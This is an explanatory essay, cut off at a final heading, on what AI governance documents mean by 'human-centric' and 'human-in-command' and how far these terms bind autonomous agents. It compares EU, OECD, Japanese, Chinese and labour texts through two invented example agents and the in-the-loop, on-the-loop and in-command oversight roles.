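# Human-centric and human-in-command: what AI governance documents mean by human control, and whether it limits autonomous agents

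## The documents, their legal force and two example agents

Governments, international bodies and companies use "human-centric" and "human-in-command" to describe the role people should keep when artificial intelligence (AI) makes decisions or takes actions. Related phrases are "human oversight", "human determination" and "under human control". Policymakers adopted most of these phrases between 2017 and 2021, when the AI systems they had in mind mostly produced a score, a label or a recommendation and left the next step to a person. Companies now also sell AI agents, which take that step themselves, for example by sending an email, making a payment or closing an account. How far the older phrases limit agents depends as much on the legal force of the document they appear in as on their wording. A company may be fined for ignoring a requirement in a statute, but usually not for ignoring the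 same requirement in a declaration of principles.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, without instruction at each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates text based on patterns in the vast amounts of text it was trained on. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer from the French data protection authority, describes how these agents work. The user gives the agent a task, and the model breaks it into steps. When a step needs outside software, such as a calendar or a payment service, the model generates a request in the format that software accepts. The model receives the result as new input and generates the next step, and this repeats until the task is done.

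The model only produces text. Other software passes on and carries out any request in that text, so a developer can make the software wait for a person's permission before, say, a payment is made. This step is called an approval prompt. Most practical discussion of human control over agents is about where these prompts occur, who answers them and what that person can see.

A chatbot answers and leaves any further action to its user. ChatGPT was purely a chatbot at its release in November 2022, but OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023 and, by Darous's account, connections to a broad range of other companies' applications only in June 2025. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that the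 chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can do the damage directly.

A scoring model does even less. It takes facts about a person or a case and returns a number, such as the likelihood that a borrower will repay. A bank employee or a fixed rule then turns the number into a decision. Agents can use scoring models as tools. A borrower may not be able to tell whether an agent or only a scoring model was used, since a score with an automatic cut-off can also lead to a refusal.

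Definitions vary widely beyond this core. Darous counts around ten in the OECD's survey *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), and some writers reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together. EU law does not define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, does not treat them as a separate category, but its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), think the omission was deliberate and that legislators defined AI by its function so that they would not have to rewrite the law for each new design. A duty written for "AI systems" therefore also binds the makers of agents, even where its drafters had something simpler in mind.

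Agents also differ in how much they do without the user. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, a distinction that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also draws. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended.

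### The kinds of document and what follows from a breach

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares official frameworks on AI agents. They come from four continents and include guidance from Singapore, New Zealand and the British data protection regulator. The EU AI Act is the only statute among them.

A statute binds the companies, public bodies or people it addresses. The EU passes two main kinds: regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which require each state to write matching rules into its own law by a set date. Once a provision applies, regulators can investigate breaches, fine offenders and in some cases order a product off the market. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems, meaning systems in listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring, do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital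 Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, so a courier company cannot break one. A government that has ratified a treaty can break it by failing to pass or enforce the laws it calls for, and the other parties usually respond by putting pressure on that government.

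Recommendations come from bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Member states adopt them jointly and report on what they have done, but no court enforces them and no regulator can fine anyone for ignoring them. Lawyers call such texts soft law. They can still influence binding law because legislators borrow from them. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

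The word "opinion" has two different meanings here. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and civil society groups, gives opinions to the EU's lawmakers, who may ignore them. Chinese government bodies issue opinions to direct the officials below them, as they did on AI agents in 2026. A Chinese company does not break a statute by disregarding such an opinion, but officials may later base binding rules on it.

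Regulators also publish guidelines on how they interpret a statute. For example, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned a final text for the end of the year. A company that follows such guidelines could still lose in court, but it has a fair idea of what the authorities will ask.

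A technical standard is a detailed specification that experts draft in a standards body. For the AI Act, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private European associations. Following their standards is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. A company that departs from the standard has to show compliance some other way. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The draft on human oversight was still in preparation. Organisations outside the EU institutions will thus decide much of what "oversight" means in practice. In *Commission asked to enhance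 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU bodies, raises the openness of the standard-setting process with the Commission.

A company code is a set of rules that a firm writes for its own products or staff and can change at will. Breaking it has legal consequences only if the breach also violates something else, such as a contract that repeats the promise or a consumer law against misleading claims. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a hybrid that model developers sign voluntarily. The Commission treats it as a practical way to comply with the AI Act, but it does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a standard.

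The main texts, in order of date:

- April 2016: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU statute, applicable since May 2018
- May 2017: EESC opinion on artificial intelligence
- April 2019: Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from an expert group that the European Commission appointed
- May 2019: OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, revised in May 2024
- September 2021: Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, Chinese government guidance
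- November 2021: UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence
- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic statement
- May 2024: Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty
- June 2024: EU AI Act, a statute
- October 2024: EU Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026
- 2026: Chinese government opinions on AI agents
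- July 2026: Digital Omnibus on AI, EU statute amending the AI Act

### Five questions for every formulation

Legal force alone does not sort the formulations, since a binding statute can contain a sentence too vague for anyone to break. Five questions get closer to whether a given sentence limits what an agent may do:

1. Does it name who must act?
2. Does it require or forbid a specific act or design feature?
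3. Can anyone observe whether the person or company complies?
4. Is there a penalty?
5. Has a court or regulator applied it to anyone?

The sentence "AI should remain under human control" does not specify who is responsible, so the developer, the company that uses the system and the employee at the screen can each assume that the duty falls on one of the others. It also does not define control. An invented example of a more specific rule is that a platform operator shall not close a worker's account until an employee has examined the case and recorded a decision. This rule makes the operator responsible and identifies the forbidden act, and an inspector can ask for the record.

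Even that rule is hard to check by observation, because a record shows who approved the closure and when, but not whether the employee examined anything. Agent developers also publish little. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with the developers, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. An outsider would often lack the information needed to check a rule about safeguards.

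The questions about penalty and application are separate because a penalty can exist for years before anyone faces it. Most of the AI Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but no authority can use it against a company for poor oversight of a high-risk system until the oversight duty itself applies. A ruling or a fine also settles what the words mean in a disputed case better than any drafting can. A sentence that fails all five questions may still have an effect, because judges and officials may use it to interpret a binding rule, but the limit then comes from the binding rule.

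### Two example agents

The courier agent, an invented example, runs a food delivery platform in a European city. The operator has instructed it to keep deliveries quick and costs low, and has given it access to the platform's systems. It offers each order to a courier according to distance, past acceptance rate and customer ratings. It raises or lowers each courier's pay per delivery, and it suspends accounts when ratings drop or a pattern of deliveries resembles fraud. A manager can watch a dashboard, but nobody approves individual actions. The couriers are self-employed, and many have no other income.

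The office assistant, also invented, serves the staff of a medium-sized firm. It has access to their email and calendars, a travel booking service and the firm's bank account. An employee asks it to arrange a trip to a supplier in Lyon and pay what the firm owes that supplier. The assistant finds the meeting date in the inbox, books a train and a hotel, emails the supplier, checks the invoice against the order and pays it. The firm chooses in the settings whether the assistant asks for permission at any of these steps.

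The two agents could be almost the same product technically. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents share one design, a language model that calls tools, and that the rules that apply to an agent depend instead on the field it works in, the actions it performs on outside systems and whose rights those actions affect. Comparing the two agents therefore shows whether a formulation limits autonomous action in general, in which case it restricts both, or only a sensitive use of AI, in which case it restricts the courier agent but not the office assistant.

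The courier agent affects people's livelihoods, and the European Commission's draft guidelines class similar systems as high-risk. One is a ride-hailing system that cuts the pay of drivers with poor ratings or slow trips. Another, on a tutoring platform, suspends a tutor's account for a month when their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, and closes it permanently if low ratings continue. The classification applies even if the workers are self-employed, and the provider cannot avoid it just by adding a human who signs off. Systems that assign jobs are harder to classify. One that assigns them by distance to the delivery address should generally not be high-risk, but one that withholds delivery slots from couriers who decline too many offers is. The operator could not avoid the classification by splitting the courier agent into a harmless dispatcher and a separate pay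 module, because the Commission would assess linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, and it expressly mentions agentic systems.

The office assistant falls outside most lists of risky uses. The Commission's draft places a corporate travel planner outside the high-risk employment uses, although that planner does less than the office assistant, since it only suggests trips and employees remain free to book their own. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of agent types, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. Marketing could change the office assistant's classification, because if a provider presents a product as fit for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of its intended purpose. This example therefore assumes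 that the seller describes the assistant, in both the contract and the advertising, as a tool for travel, correspondence and invoices. Such a tool can still pay a forged invoice or email a confidential contract to a competitor, and either mistake may be hard for the firm to undo.

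## What "human-centric" means

"Human-centric" came into AI policy from product design, where "human-centred" has a fairly precise meaning. In human-centred design, the designers of an interactive product study the people who will use it, fit it to their tasks and abilities, and test early versions on them. The International Organization for Standardization has published a standard for this since 1999. A team that designed the office assistant this way would watch employees book trips and pay invoices, then check whether they understood each approval prompt. It could measure the result, for example by counting mistakes.

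In policy, "human-centric" covers much more than it does in design and is harder to measure. Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, find that policy papers mainly use it to bundle ethical principles and human rights into a goal or vision. They worry that the word brought some of the design tradition with it, leading policymakers to think of citizens as users of a product. The courier agent's users are the manager at the dashboard and the couriers who tap "accept" in an app. Designers could make the dashboard and the app pleasant to use without changing the formula that sets the couriers' pay.

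### The official wording

The European Commission's policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (8 April 2019) describes AI as "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people". It says that the ultimate aim is human well-being, and that AI applications should respect fundamental rights and enhance people's abilities rather than replace them. The paper supports the seven requirements in the expert group's ethics guidelines, the first of which is human agency and oversight, but notes that the guidelines create no new legal obligations. It also gives a commercial reason for the policy, which is that a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would help European companies compete.

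Japan had adopted its own text, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, ten days earlier. Under the first of its seven principles, the Human-Centric Principle, the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights that the Constitution and international standards guarantee. AI should also expand people's abilities and let "diverse people" pursue their own well-being. People must "judge and decide for themselves how to use it", which comes close to what other documents call human-in-command. The principles address society as a whole, and lawmakers and public administrators in particular. A later guideline from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) still lists human-centricity as a consideration, but it relies on voluntary action and deliberately sets no single standard.

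Japan also chaired the G20, the group of large economies, in 2019. That June, the G20's trade and digital ministers committed to a "human-centered" approach to AI. They attached principles taken from the OECD Recommendation and described them as non-binding. The OECD changed the Recommendation's wording in 2024.

The EU then put the phrase into a statute. *Article 1*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, states that the law is meant to improve the internal market, support innovation and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and that it should also give people's health, safety and fundamental rights strong protection. The European Parliament had stated the aim in similar words in its June 2023 amendments, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Promoting uptake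 means encouraging more use of such AI, so the protective part of the sentence is the clause about health, safety and rights.

The recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the numbered reasons printed before its articles, add a little detail. Recital 6 calls for "a human-centric technology" that serves as a tool for people and increases their well-being, which is almost exactly how the European Commission had put it five years earlier. Recital 8 mentions the "European human-centric approach to AI" alongside the ambition to lead the world in secure and ethical AI. Neither recital defines "human-centric", and Article 1 doesn't either, as Krištofík (2026) observes in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

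### Welfare, rights and rank

These texts use "human-centric" in at least three senses. In the welfare sense, AI should leave people better off. In the rights sense, AI must not violate anyone's rights, even if doing so would benefit most people. In the ranking sense, human beings have a higher moral status than machines.

The ranking sense is easiest to find in the expert group's ethics guidelines. Krištofík quotes a passage that grants people a "moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. The guidelines' glossary puts more emphasis on rights. It defines the human-centric approach as keeping human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. It also includes consideration for the environment, other living beings and future generations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house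 science service, later chose this definition as the most useful for policymaking.

The senses can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose the courier agent finds that suspending the slowest tenth of couriers without notice would speed up deliveries across the city. On the welfare reading, the suspensions might be acceptable if customers, restaurants and the remaining couriers gain more than the suspended couriers lose. On the rights reading, a suspended courier can object that nobody heard her side, however large the total gain. The ranking sense doesn't help decide this case, because everyone with something at stake is human. It would matter if someone argued that an AI system had interests of its own, for example as a reason not to switch it off.

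Giving humans a high moral rank also does not give them control. In surgery, the patient's interests come first, but the surgeon decides where to cut. An agent could likewise put human interests above everything else and still make all the decisions itself, so a document that requires human-centric AI in any of these senses does not thereby require a person to decide anything.

National strategies can use the term even more loosely. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, a 2022 study of several such strategies, finds that Finland's makes a "human-centered direction" one of its key action points but never defines it. The term is sometimes a generic adjective, sometimes refers to the well-being of citizens, companies and society, and sometimes means giving individuals more power over their data. If the well-being of companies counts as human-centric, almost any profitable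 product could qualify.

Sigfrids and colleagues argue that policy papers rely too heavily on the rights sense, because rights set only a minimum and human flourishing requires more. That is a fair criticism of the papers' ambition. But the rights sense is probably the most useful of the three for limiting agents, because courts have long experience deciding whether someone has violated a right and very little deciding whether a product increases human well-being.

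### "People-centred" in Chinese documents

Chinese AI documents use the phrase *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "taking people as the foundation". The official English version of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative translates it as "people-centered". The word *ren* can mean a person, people or humankind, so it is unclear from the phrase alone whether it refers to individuals.

The political history of *yi ren wei ben*, the Chinese phrase for "people-centred", suggests that it refers to people collectively. The Communist Party made the phrase part of its development policy in 2003, under Hu Jintao, and official explanations took *ren* to mean the broad masses of the people. A related slogan from Xi Jinping's time, *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, is unambiguous because it uses *renmin*, "the people" as a political body. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative follows its mention of a people-centred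 approach with the well-being of humanity, the security of society, and the rights and interests of humanity, all of which belong to groups.

This difference is easy to miss in English because "people" can mean either several individuals or a whole nation. A European diplomat who reads "people-centred AI" may think of individuals with rights against the state and companies, while a Chinese official may think of the public interest as the Party defines it. Both could be satisfied with signing a joint statement that uses the phrase.

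The two readings give different answers when a system helps the public at the expense of a few. A city government could call the courier agent people-centred if it brought cheap meals to millions of residents and kept delivery riders off congested roads, even if several thousand couriers had no way to contest a suspension. That defence would fail on the rights reading. Still, the difference is one of emphasis, since China's 2021 ethical norms also say developers should respect human rights and privacy, and the EU's texts mention democracy and the well-being of society. A bigger difference may be who can make a claim. An individual can go to court to enforce a right, but someone has to represent the interests of "the people", and in China the Party claims that role.

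### Which humans?

Philosophers have raised a similar problem about the "human" in the Western phrase. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) examines prominent writing on human-centred AI and finds five features in its picture of the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, the picture is of one typical human who acts alone, uses tools to reach goals, consists mostly of mental abilities and stands apart from the rest of nature. The paper argues that this picture leaves out politics, and draws on the twentieth-century political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought of human existence as essentially a political life.

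This criticism applies directly to the couriers. The welfare sense adds up their gains and losses, and the rights sense protects each of them separately, but neither gives them a joint say in the rule that suspends them. The EESC's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence (Communication)*, its opinion on the 2019 policy paper, makes a similar point in practical terms, calling for employers to inform and consult workers before introducing AI likely to change how work is organised and supervised. Sigfrids and colleagues would go beyond the workplace, adding the perspectives of communities and society to that of the user and bringing affected people into public decisions about AI.

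Krištofík rejects the human-centric starting point, arguing that the EU's approach assumes a sharp line between human and machine and takes the human to be a rational individual who works, owns property and exercises control. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, had already called the human-centric approach "anachronistic" and "trivially true". Krištofík would replace it with an "ontocentric" approach, in which the law treats people, machines and the environment as parts of one network. Oversight would then consist of transparency duties for developers, continuous monitoring, and an understanding of the system spread among everyone involved with it, and would no longer depend on one person approving outputs.

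The network picture is partly sensible for the courier agent, since no manager could seriously examine hundreds of pay changes an hour. As a basis for law, though, it risks making the problem of responsibility worse. A courier who loses her account needs to know whom to complain about, and the operator would welcome a law that assigned accountability to an "assemblage" of human and non-human actors.

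### The charge of empty rhetoric

Legal scholars have a more down-to-earth complaint. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, describes a "nominal legal humanism" that formally puts the human being at the centre of the law but does not follow through. One example is copyright. American judges say that human authors are at the centre of copyright law, yet publishers and other intermediaries usually get the money. Applied to "human-centric" AI, the argument goes like this:

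1. The phrase does not identify anyone who must act.
2. It does not forbid anything.
3. Governments use the same kind of language while they remove or delay rules.
4. So the phrase constrains nobody and mainly serves to reassure the public.

The first premise holds for all the official texts above. Article 1 of the AI Act states the legislators' aims for the law and does not address a company. Japan's principle makes "appropriate stakeholders" responsible for the consequences of AI "depending on the nature of the problem", without saying who they are. The EESC seems to have noticed this gap in 2019, when it asked for clear rules assigning responsibility to specific people or legal entities.

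The AI Act does contain such rules, but they are in other articles and use other words. *About the Limits of the AI Act* (Stănescu, 2026) counts 473 uses of "persons" in the Act, 134 of them in "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. It also counts 72 uses of "human" in compound expressions such as "human oversight", "human intervention" and "human-centric". These figures fit the view that the Act relies mainly on the legal category of the person, but they are weak evidence, because the paper does not explain its counting method or give a separate figure for "human-centric". Frequency is also a poor measure of a word's legal importance, since one use in a prohibition can matter more than fifty in the recitals.

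Japan's Human-Centric Principle forbids infringing fundamental rights, but that prohibition comes from the Constitution and international standards, so the principle forbids little that was previously allowed. In its 2019 paper, the Commission mostly describes what AI "should" do. Sigfrids and colleagues conclude that the concept has little operational value without a common definition, and they warn of "ethics washing", in which organisations point to their principles instead of changing what they do.

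For the third premise, Blaszczyk relies mainly on American examples. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made "human flourishing" a goal of AI policy as part of a firmly deregulatory programme. In a speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for deregulation and assured his audience that AI would never replace human beings. These texts share the tone of the European ones, but they do not use the term "human-centric", so they show only that humanist language in general is compatible with deregulation.

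The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, repeats the aim of promoting human-centric AI in Recital 1. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for those in listed uses. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now only have to take measures to support its development. The legislators attribute the delay to the lack of finished standards and national authorities, and maintain that the level of protection stays the same. They also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The law therefore loosens some rules and tightens others, and readers could not have predicted which from the phrase "human-centric".

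So the premises are largely right, but the conclusion goes too far. The premises show only that the phrase is not binding on its own. It could still influence how judges and officials apply binding rules.

### The reply: purposes guide interpretation

The best defence of the phrase "human-centric" is that a law's stated purpose can affect how courts interpret it. When the wording of an EU law is unclear, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also looks at the context and at what the law is meant to achieve. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court had to decide whether the EU's data protection directive covered a search engine run by an American company whose Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. That depended on whether the company handled the data "in the context of the activities" of the subsidiary. The Court refused to read those words narrowly, because the directive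 aimed to protect people's fundamental rights effectively and completely, and it held that the directive applied.

A court could treat the AI Act the same way. Suppose a platform operator argues that a manager with a dashboard satisfies Article 14's human oversight requirement, although the agent suspends couriers faster than the manager can read their names. A judge might cite Article 1 in favour of a stricter reading. Despite the criticism of the phrase "human-centric", Krištofík also considers it important for interpreting the Act. Recital 7 gives this view some support because, under it, the rules for high-risk systems should take into account the expert group's guidelines, which contain the fullest definition of the phrase.

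This will probably help only a little. The purpose that helped in *Google Spain* was the protection of fundamental rights, which Article 1 of the AI Act lists separately, so a judge who wants to protect the couriers can rely on it and ignore "human-centric". Article 1 also lists the internal market and innovation, which the operator's lawyers would surely quote. Recitals are weaker still, since the Court has held that they cannot justify departing from what the articles provide.

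The defence also rests on how the Court treats purposes in general, not on a judgment about this phrase. Judges have had little opportunity to use the phrase where it would matter most, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

European Union legislators have already used the AI Act's purposes to justify a rule, stating in the amending law that the new ban on non-consensual sexual images pursues the Act's objectives. But the recital's argument is based on sexual violence, dignity and the rights of children, and it would be just as convincing without the term "human-centric".

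Blaszczyk also concedes to the defenders that lobbyists would hardly try to destroy these laws if they had no significance. That is true of the laws as a whole, but it is less clear that any lobbyist has spent money to remove the word "human-centric", which costs companies nothing. In *Between Principle and Practice*, Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026) compare the AI Act with the principles of digital humanism, a school of thought that wants technology to protect people and strengthen democracy. They credit the Act's attention to fundamental rights but find that, even with all its operative articles, it fulfils this wider vision only in part.

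### The phrase applied to the two agents

The phrase in Article 1 fails on the first four of the five questions. It does not name who must act, and it does not require or forbid a specific act or design feature. An inspector can observe whether an agent keeps a log or asks before making a payment, but to judge whether it is human-centric, the inspector must first choose one of the term's senses and a way to measure it. The Act's fines are for breaches of other articles. The fifth question is whether a court or regulator has applied the phrase to anyone, and the high-risk duties cannot supply an example until they take effect. Japan's principle does better on the second question because it prohibits infringing rights, though that prohibition gets its force from the Constitution.

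The operator of the courier agent could sincerely call it human-centric, because customers get their food quickly, couriers choose their own hours, and no one ranks the software's interests above theirs. A couriers' union could just as sincerely disagree, pointing to pay cuts and unexplained suspensions. A regulator could not settle the dispute using the phrase alone. If the agent is a high-risk system, the duties for such systems will settle much of it, and the statement of purpose may help the couriers in borderline cases.

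The office assistant would count as human-centric in all three senses. It saves employees tedious work, rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights and does what people tell it. Yet it can pay a forged invoice before anyone has checked it. Since the assistant is not a high-risk system, the Act's oversight duties do not cover it, and a judge would have no oversight duty to interpret in light of Article 1. The seller could keep advertising the assistant as human-centric even if the firm turned off every approval prompt.

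## What "human-in-command" means, and how it differs from being in or on the loop

"Human-in-command" entered European AI policy through an opinion that the EESC adopted on 31 May 2017. Catelijne Muller, from the committee's Workers' Group, drafted it. The opinion's main recommendation is an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". The EESC (2019) reused this English wording in a later position paper.

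Muller wanted more than technical control, although that sentence could be read as requiring only an off switch on every machine. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the EESC's press release on the opinion, she said people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks to hand over to it. In her view, people should decide whether a machine does certain jobs, provides care or makes medical decisions at all. By the time someone is supervising a running system, that decision has already been made.

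The EESC adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The wide majority may be partly due to the term's vagueness, since the opinion uses it in several places without defining it precisely. In the recommendations, "human-in-command" refers to control over machines in general. In the passage on employment, workers should keep enough autonomy and control over their jobs. The term also follows a discussion of emergency off switches for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

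The opinion is more concrete where it doesn't use the term. The committee wanted someone to decide which choices AI may make and when a person must step in, but did not say who. It supported a ban on autonomous weapons. It also opposed legal personality for robots, because a manufacturer that could shift liability to its machine would have less reason to prevent harm. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also proposed that who decides should depend on the degree of risk, with humans deciding when it is high.

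### The Expert Group's three definitions

Muller was also a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission. The group had 52 members and received more than 500 comments on its first draft, as its coordinator Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It put human-in-command next to two older terms and defined all three, in a passage that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces online:

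- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group adds that this is often "neither possible nor desirable".
- Human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation.
- Human-in-command: a person can oversee the system's overall activity, "including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact", and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

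Under the guidelines, command can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, or making sure that someone can override its decisions. A company in command may therefore put a person in the loop or on the loop, or decide that neither is necessary. Yet the European Commission's web page on the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command side by side as ways to achieve oversight. In the self-assessment list that the Expert Group published in July 2020, a company ticks whichever of the three apply. It could tick "human-in-command" because its directors chose the system, even if nobody has looked at the system since.

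The decision-makers had also changed since 2017. Muller had in mind a choice for society, which governments, employers and unions would make together. Smuha explains that the guidelines address "AI practitioners", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, excluding end users and consumers. The group gave its advice to governments in a separate document. The group's definition of command in the guidelines therefore mostly concerns a company's choice to use a system.

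### The term in labour policy

The Global Commission on the Future of Work published *Work for a brighter future* in January 2019, a few months before the guidelines. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, had convened the commission, but the commissioners wrote that they alone were responsible for the report. They recommended a human-in-command approach to technology, which they explained in the executive summary as ensuring that human beings take "the final decisions affecting work".

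This is stricter than the Expert Group's definition, possibly much stricter. If "decisions affecting work" includes every order the courier agent assigns and every change in pay, a person would have to make thousands of decisions a day, and the operator would have little reason to use the agent. If the phrase covers only serious decisions such as dismissal, the agent could go on assigning orders and a person would decide on suspensions. The commission doesn't specify in its summary which decisions the phrase covers.

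It also wanted workers and managers to negotiate the design of work, and proposed an international governance system for digital labour platforms. A note in the full report excludes platforms that assign local work through an app, such as food delivery, from the discussion because local law covers them. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president and the commission's co-chair, described the aim more loosely. VOA News quotes him as wanting technology that frees workers and improves work "rather than reducing their control".

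In June 2020 the European Social Partners (2020), the federations that represent employers and trade unions at EU level, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that mentions the "human in control principle" but does not define it. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, repeats the phrase in its summary, also without defining it. The signatories agree that human control over machines "should be guaranteed in the workplace", but the principle appears in a list of "measures to be considered". The same list includes letting workers request human intervention when an AI system plays a part in hiring, evaluation or dismissal.

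The agreement also calls for respecting employers' prerogatives in organising work, which probably leaves management to decide whether to introduce an AI system. It covers platform workers only if they have an employment relationship, so it does not cover the self-employed couriers in the example. The signatories' member organisations had three years to implement it. If they had neither acted nor reported after four years, the European federations would decide with their national counterparts how to proceed.

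### A place in the process and authority over it

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands while a system produces decisions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial metaphor hides the important difference, which is causal. They call a person in the loop "constitutive" because the process cannot produce a decision without her, and they compare her role to a gate. A person on the loop is "corrective", which they compare to a switch, because the process produces decisions without her by default but she can prevent or change them.

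Suppose the courier agent is set up to suspend accounts. If it needs a manager to click "approve" before each suspension, she is a gate. If it suspends the account after ten minutes unless she objects, she is a switch. While she is at lunch, the agent can't suspend any accounts under the first arrangement, but it can suspend every account on its list under the second. Yet a well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts the two on neighbouring levels, as though the second gave the machine only slightly more authority.

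Baum and Laux also distinguish three times at which a person can correct a system:

- Synchronous: the manager watches live and can stop a suspension before it takes effect.
- Asynchronous: she reads the week's log on Friday and changes the settings, too late for the couriers whom the agent suspended on Tuesday.
- Anticipatory: she sets limits beforehand, for example that the agent may never suspend a courier for declining orders, and revises them once she sees how it behaves.

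Baum and Laux count the limits as ordinary design, not human involvement, if nobody can revise them while the system is in service. They expect anticipatory control to still work for agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow live. Their category also helps make sense of the Expert Group's odd reference to the "design cycle" in its definition of on-the-loop.

A person who approves each decision is in the loop, but may not be overseeing the system. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, in order to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who has to click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging any of them, does not meet this definition. If the courier agent proposed 600 pay changes an hour, the manager would have six seconds to judge each one. The problem is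 the lack of judgement, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve decisions and oversee the system. They warn that the two roles conflict, and suggest an independent overseer at a higher level who looks for patterns across many decisions.

The taxonomy covers a system in operation, not the original decision to use one. But the same causal test also works for that decision. The process is then "let an agent suspend couriers" rather than "suspend this courier", and the person whose consent is required to begin it is in command of it. The table compares the positions for the two example agents.

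| Position | Courier agent | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A manager must approve each suspension before it takes effect | An employee must approve each payment before the assistant makes it |
| On the loop | A manager watches the dashboard and can stop a suspension | The finance team receives an alert and has an hour to cancel a payment |
| In command | The platform's directors decide whether the agent may suspend anyone at all | The firm's management decides whether to connect the assistant to the bank account |

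A supervisor on the loop may well be able to shut an agent down, as someone in command can, since Baum and Laux count an intervention that stops the whole process as corrective. The roles differ when someone has to decide whether to turn the agent back on. A supervisor normally stops an agent because it has gone wrong, while someone in command can also refuse to use one that works perfectly, for instance because she thinks a machine should not decide who loses an income.

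Writers on oversight do not always distinguish these levels. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe human-in-command as authority over a system's objectives and consider it suitable for public policy and defence. But their example is a researcher in a clinical trial who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks. Baum and Laux would call this researcher a gate. If "human-in-command" covers this role, a company could add an approval prompt and claim to have a human in command, even if nobody had asked whether the company should use the system.

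### Who is the commanding human?

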